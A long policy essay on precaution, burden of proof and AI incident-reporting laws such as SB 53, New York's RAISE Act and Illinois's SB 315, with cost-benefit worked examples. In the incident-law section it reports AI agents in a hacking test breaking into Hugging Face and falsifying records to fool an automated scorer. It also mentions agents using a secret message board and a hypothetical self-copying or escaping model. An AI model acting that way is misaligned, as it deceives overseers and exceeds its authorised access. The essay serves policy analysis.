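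The usual argument for restricting AI models is the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. Under its strong form, anyone who wants to do something potentially dangerous must first show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others object that the strong form forbids every option, including caution. Blocking an AI model could prevent an attack, but it could also lead to deaths by delaying a medical treatment. People tend to notice the dangers of something new and overlook the dangers they already live with.

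This objection doesn't refute the weak form, but a government can't use the weak form alone to decide how much protection is justified. That decision also requires at least a rough comparison of costs and benefits.

### A billion-dollar rule

Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $500 billion loss by a fifth. If p is the chance of the loss without the rule, the expected loss that the rule prevents is

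p × 0.2 × $500 billion = p × $100 billion

If a rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss that has probability p, the expected savings exceed the cost whenever p is above 1%. A government could be 98% confident that the loss will never happen and still have good reason to adopt the rule. If it waited until the loss was more likely than not, it could turn down a rule that prevents almost $50 billion of expected losses for $1 billion. Scientists need a high standard of proof because they want to add only reliable claims to accepted knowledge, but the right standard for a government deciding whether to buy protection depends on the stakes.

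The figure of 1% is only as good as the numbers behind it. In general, a rule pays when

p > cost / (reduction × loss)

If the rule cuts the risk by 2% rather than 20%, p must exceed 10%. If the rule raises the risk by driving work to less careful developers, no value of p can justify it. The cost should include the benefits people lose, for example when a useful product is delayed, and these can be much larger than the cost of compliance.

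Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody knows p. Suppose two equally credible groups of experts put it at 0.1% and 5%. The rule seems worthwhile if p is the ordinary average, 2.55%, but not if it is the geometric mean, about 0.7%, which forecasters sometimes prefer when estimates differ by large factors. The decision then depends on the choice of averaging method, which few voters would recognise as a political question.

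This problem is worse when the possible loss is very large. If the loss were $500 trillion, the rule would be worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 100,000, and nobody can intuitively tell a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance. Someone could therefore justify almost any rule by imagining a bad enough outcome.

A government that refuses to estimate p, but accepts the other figures and rejects the rule, is acting as if p were below 1%. The calculation is most useful for showing which number the disagreement depends on. If all plausible estimates of p are on the same side of the threshold, the government doesn't need a precise one. If they fall on both sides, it should look for a cheaper rule, or one whose value depends less on p.

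The government may also be able to change its mind. Suppose the rule costs $100 million a year for ten years, and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is, there is a 5% chance of the $500 billion loss, spread evenly over the ten years. If it isn't, there is no chance. Overall p is 0.5%, so a permanent rule isn't worth its cost. But a one-year study will show whether the danger is real.

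| What the government does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Never adopts the rule | $0 |
| Adopts it for ten years, whatever the study finds | −$500 million |
| Waits for the study, then adopts the rule at once if the danger is real | $360 million |
| Adopts the rule now and repeals it if the danger is not real | $310 million |
| Waits for the study, then needs two more years to pass the rule | $280 million |

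Waiting for the study is the best choice if the government can act as soon as it has the results, because during the year of the study the rule would cost $100 million and prevent expected losses of only $50 million. But if a new law takes two more years to pass, it is better to adopt the rule now. The speed of repeal matters too. If legislators would keep an unnecessary rule half the time, adopting it now would lose about $95 million on average. An expiry date, after which the rule lapses unless legislators renew it, would make that less likely.

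The calculation also changes if the rule itself produces the evidence. Suppose researchers can do the study only if the rule makes developers share their records. Waiting would then produce no evidence and no gain, while adopting the rule now would still gain $310 million. This is the strongest version of Casper and colleagues' argument, and it holds even though the danger in this calculation is probably not real.

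The example assumes a perfect study, but many studies of AI miss real dangers. If this study detected only 70% of them, waiting for it would gain about $250 million rather than $360 million. The example also assumes that a mistake made while waiting can be corrected at the usual cost. Once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, no later rule can recall every copy, so the case for acting before publication is stronger than it is before an ordinary release.

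### When tests cannot rule out a danger

Developers already have to decide whether to act before the evidence is conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not tell whether the model had passed the threshold for ASL-3, a set of stronger safeguards in its safety policy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that ASL-3 makes it harder to use a model for catastrophic harm or to steal its weights. The company applied ASL-3 anyway as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that the company's policy allows it to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

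According to Bengio and colleagues, several other companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

When a test is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous. The tests confirm the danger in eight models and appear to rule it out in 50, one of which is in fact dangerous. The other 42 results are inconclusive, and 11 of those models are dangerous. If the developer adds safeguards only when it has confirmed a danger, it will release 12 dangerous models without them. If it adds safeguards unless it has ruled the danger out, it will release only one dangerous model without them, but will also put safeguards on 31 harmless models. The stricter policy is better if releasing a dangerous model without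 safeguards is at least three times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If the danger is that a model could help someone make biological weapons, most people would think releasing it without safeguards is far worse than that.

| Approach | Who has to show what | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | The government has to show that a danger exists | No new restriction |
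| If-then commitment | Testers have to find a capability named in advance | No added safeguards |
| Safeguards unless ruled out | The developer has to show that the capability is absent | The developer adds safeguards |
| Safety case | The developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer does not go ahead |
| Vetted access | The user has to show a legitimate purpose | The user gets the restricted version |

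Precaution does burden people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and pass them to a weaker model, although they act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later the company cut its biology blocks by about 85%, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A developer that controls its model can correct excessive caution fairly easily.

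A developer can also fail to apply safeguards it has promised. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed in its August risk report that the filters had not covered a large set of exchanges with contractors for 11 months. A strict burden of proof offers little protection if nobody checks that the safeguards are working.

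The judgements have become harder as models have become more capable. Anthropic was not certain that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general use. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Here weaker evidence of safety led to a higher estimate of risk, as it should when the developer has to show that a model is safe.

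Anthropic has also reduced its reliance on a single yes-or-no decision by releasing one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A vaccine researcher therefore doesn't have to wait until Anthropic knows exactly how dangerous the model is. But vetting takes time, and a small laboratory in a poor country may find it harder than a large company to prove its good intentions.

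A safety case puts a heavier burden on the developer. It is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators can't run an installation unless a regulator accepts their case that they have found and controlled the major hazards.

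Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much in common with a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models consists of numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Critics can therefore dispute a particular claim instead of a general assurance of safety. But unlike the operator of an oil platform, Anthropic also decides whether its own argument is good enough. Outside reviewers such as METR can publish their disagreement, but the company doesn't need a regulator to accept the argument before it uses the model.

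### If this is found, then do that

If-then commitments let people agree on a response before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives them the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". For example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer might have to protect the weights from terrorists and show that even a determined person could not get that advice from the model.

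People who disagree about whether or when a capability will appear can accept the same commitment. Those who think it never will expect the safeguards to cost nothing, while those who expect it next year know that a response is ready. The 2024 essay in Transformer presents this as the natural common ground for the two sides of the SB 1047 debate. Until a test finds the capability, developers only have to write a plan and keep testing. Bommasani and his co-authors had asked for a very similar blueprint that matches possible discoveries to policy responses.

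The sides may still disagree about who should write the commitments. Developers could make them voluntarily, governments could require developers to write and follow their own, or governments could write them. Transformer prefers the second arrangement, which was also the approach in SB 1047. It argues that companies under competitive pressure may break voluntary promises, but that governments don't yet know enough to set the details in law.

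If-then commitments depend on the tests that trigger them. If a test misses a dangerous capability, the developer adds no safeguards and still keeps its promise. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring safeguards whenever it can't rule the capability out, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But the commitment then appeals less to sceptics, because safeguards could become routine even if the danger never appears.

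Thresholds are also easy to dispute and to change. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic announced new versions of two of its thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold, since the first version of almost any test is crude. But a threshold does not constrain a developer that can revise it just as a model approaches it. To prevent this, an outside body could approve changes, or the developer could apply a new threshold only to later models.

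Safeguards also take time to build. If a model gains a dangerous capability in January, testers find it in July, and the safeguards take nine months to build, people could use the capability without safeguards for 15 months. Anthropic avoided some of this delay by starting work on ASL-3 safeguards while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. Governments need to prepare in advance too. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Officials would have to know which agency was in charge and whether it could legally make the company that owned the computers shut them down.

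## Which rules produce better evidence, and have they worked so far?

Evidence-seeking policies are rules meant mainly to produce information about risks. For example, a law might require developers to report accidents but place no limits on what their models can do. People who disagree about whether to restrict AI often agree on such rules, which makes them easier to pass. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted some, but the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect as of December 2026.

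### Fifteen goals

Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for evidence-seeking rules in February 2025. The table groups them by the obstacle each would mainly help overcome.

| Obstacle | Goals |
|---|---|
| Careful studies take too long | Government institutes that study AI risks; a register of frontier models; basic facts about each model and its intended uses |
| The worst failures are rare | Reports on how people use models after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content; documented shutdown procedures |
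| Outsiders see little | Developers' own risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; descriptions of security measures; records of computing power used; access to all these documents; power for courts to compare developers' documents; protection for whistleblowers |

Over half of the goals concern what outsiders can see. Rules can help most directly here, because a government can order a company to hand over documents. It can't shorten an eight-week trial, but it can help researchers start sooner. If developers have to register a model even when only their own staff will use it, a research team can start planning a study before the public release.

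Incident reports help with rare failures by pooling several developers' experience. Suppose a serious failure happens once in 10 million agent tasks, and five developers each run 4 million tasks a month. Each developer has about a 33% chance of seeing the failure in a given month, but the chance that at least one of them will see it is about 86%. If that developer has to report it, the others could learn about it without having to experience it themselves.

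Nine of the goals require only that developers write things down. Companies may not do this voluntarily, because a record of a known danger can help someone sue them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company. A developer that investigates a danger can therefore end up in a worse legal position than one that never looks. If every developer has to keep records, and courts and the public can read them, developers no longer gain an advantage by avoiding the subject.

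Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and judged that the EU fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five. The United States fully met only one, by having an AI safety institute. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments.

### The California report and the laws that followed

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom had requested after vetoing SB 1047, came out in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, a leading advocate of evidence-based AI policy, was one of its two lead writers. The report counts simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, because the science of testing AI is still immature. It doesn't support or oppose any particular bill, but it recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would publish information about their models and safety practices, and others could check it with the help of independent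 evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

California turned much of this into law that September with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch." Its effective date was January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

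New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and in March signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers can use its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

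| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Each developer's safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments for each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
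| What only officials get | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same | Much the same | Safety frameworks, a report on each model, and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | Much the same | Yearly independent audit | Independent evaluations in most cases |
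| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| First official summary of incidents due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | No date set |

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. All three shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

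Summaries of risks from internal use may be the most valuable new information, because tests before release can come too late to catch those risks. Large developers normally have to send a summary every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule just by informing the state in writing, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the emergency services office that receives the reports. In New York and Illinois, officials will have to agree to the change.

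### What the Illinois auditors will check

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors will assess a developer's internal controls and check whether it has met its duties under the law, including following its own safety framework. They won't have to decide whether the developer's models are safe, so a developer that follows a weak framework could pass.

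Even so, these audits would be a real improvement on taking a company's word for it. Auditors will see unredacted documents, though the developer can require them to read the documents on its premises and can forbid note-taking. They will have to describe any material failure to comply and explain how they reached their conclusions. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

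Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while Chamber of Progress, a trade group, called its audit requirements "all liability and no standards". Didech, a legislator who supported the bill, told the local radio station My Rewind 93.5 that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits.

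Both sides have a point. An accounting firm can check whether a company followed its written procedures, such as whether it ran a promised test before releasing a model. But auditors have no generally accepted standards for judging whether the test was any good. Legislators delayed the audits from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors some time to develop such standards.

### An attack that nobody had to report

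SB 53, California's law on reporting AI incidents, had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency services office, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
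- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

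The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the first three don't apply to the Hugging Face attack and that the fourth may not either. The agents falsified some records to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But for the fourth to apply, someone would also have to show that the agents' deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is much harder.

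New York and Illinois copied these definitions. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to events that developers have to report. Under the first definition, a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights until somebody got hurt. The laws also don't cover most near misses, from which other companies could learn the most.

The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, so it comes closer to covering an attack like this one. It is less clear whether the code covers a model that its developer never meant to release, like the one behind most of the attack.

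SB 1047 would probably have come closer too, because it would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower one.

Reporting laws also depend on developers noticing what their models do. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. California also lets the public file reports, so a victim can tell the state about an attack before the developer knows about it.

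### What the laws have produced so far

As of early December 2026, there was no official count of reports under SB 53. The first summary is due January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's list of reports that agencies owe the legislature. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. In the EU, incident reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the code doesn't provide for a public count. Nobody has completed an audit under the Illinois law because the audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

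California's first summary may be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, that could mean nothing serious happened, developers missed what did happen, or the definition is too narrow. The Hugging Face attack makes the last explanation quite likely. The summary would be more useful if it also included the number of reports that fell short of the threshold and the number that came from the public.

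California officials may already have two or three rounds of summaries about internal use from each large developer. If so, they could check whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned any of the warning signs its staff saw in May and June, though the public can't.

SB 53 has also required developers to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments, but the largest developers were already publishing similar documents. For them, the main change is that California can now fine them for breaking their own promises. Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, after finding that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. This is how a safety framework should work, but OpenAI had one before SB 53, so the law may not be the reason for the pause.

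The evidence that changed policy most came from outside the reporting system. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and outside investigators supplied many of the details. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed.

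The resulting proposals came out on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement by the governor's office, the state would set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, order a model to be shut down immediately. These are recommendations, and most would presumably need new legislation.

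Newsom has signed two related bills. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess a model's safety. These could supply some of the expertise that auditors lack.

The November proposals include restrictions as well as reporting duties. Evidence seems to have persuaded Californian officials to go beyond reporting rules, as Casper and colleagues had said it might, but little of that evidence came from SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, still calls the law a "critical first step". It says California should make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and build up its capacity to test models.

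### When only the government sees the evidence

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. This access could produce excellent evidence, because government specialists may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators don't.

Officials have also shown that they can affect releases. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

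But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which tests the government runs, whether it treats all companies the same, or how often it finds a problem. Some of this has to stay secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone build it. The number of models tested, the length of each test and the broad types of risk would be much safer to publish.

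Evidence that stays inside government can still prevent harm, but it does much less to help researchers improve their tests or to help voters judge whether officials acted wisely. Officials can also be less sure of seeing the next model under a voluntary framework, since a developer can stop taking part.

### Paperwork, secrecy and small companies

Critics often object that disclosure laws produce documents without changing what anyone does. Some of the state laws' requirements are trivial. For each new model, developers must publish their website address and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, but they write these assessments themselves and can redact trade secrets.

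The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the New York and Illinois texts also require developers to describe and justify their redactions where they safely can. Whether this is enough depends partly on the fines. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue expects to lose $10 million in business if it reports an embarrassing incident. A $1 million fine wouldn't make reporting worthwhile, even if the company were certain to pay it. The EU's largest possible fine for that company is $600 million, so even a 2% chance of paying it would outweigh the lost business. Bad publicity from getting caught may worry the company more than a California fine would, but only if somebody is likely to find out.

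Another objection is that incident reports could help attackers, for example by revealing how an agent got past a company's defences. The state laws therefore keep the reports confidential and have officials publish only anonymous summaries.

This protects companies, but it also means that other developers learn about incidents later. The Illinois law lets officials pass a report to other parts of government but doesn't mention other developers. If an agent escapes from a widely used kind of test environment in January 2027, other companies might not learn of it from the state until the first summary comes out two years later. United Airlines' warning failed to reach TWA's pilots in much the same way. Officials could instead send developers a short anonymous warning as soon as the company that reported the escape has fixed the weakness.

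The revenue threshold largely addresses the concern that reporting duties weigh more heavily on small companies, which have fewer lawyers and safety staff. In New York and Illinois, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a very large model still has to publish some basic facts and report critical incidents, but the main fines apply only to large developers. A company just above the threshold still bears a heavier burden, relative to its size, than a much larger one.

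The thresholds may leave out too much. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more laws. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power by pointing out that a reporting rule that covers a harmless model only creates some unnecessary paperwork. This is a good reason to set the threshold low, but it doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The California report recommends that policymakers be able to change a threshold over time, or replace computing power with a better measure.

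### Companies that look harder for problems

A reporting law, like an incident database, can make careful developers look worse than careless ones. The quarterly summaries have a similar weakness, because a developer that rarely assesses internal risk has little to summarise.

Independent sources can reveal which companies aren't looking for failures. Suppose two developers each have 20 serious failures in a year. One finds and reports 16 and the other only four, so the careful developer seems four times as dangerous. Now suppose employees and outside researchers independently discover ten failures at each company. On average, the careful developer will already have reported eight of its ten, and the careless one only two. In practice, outsiders will tend to find the more obvious failures, which even a careless company may have noticed, so the real gap in the share of failures each company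 reports could be wider than this comparison shows.

Employees are often the first to know that a company has missed or ignored something. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. In Illinois, they can report to the state or to a manager with authority over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The company's directors normally see these reports at least once a quarter, so a warning is less likely to stop with a middle manager.

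These protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who noticed agents using a secret message board might not qualify. An employee might also struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that a few strange messages pointed to a catastrophic risk. Other employment laws may protect some of these people. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains no whistleblower protections, though it allows officials to add reporting requirements without a new law.

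To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, outside researchers may have to ask it to, which can break the developer's terms of use. The developer could then close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take either step against researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as telling the company about a flaw before publishing it. Both the California report and Casper and colleagues' list include safe harbours, but none of the three state laws requires developers to offer one.
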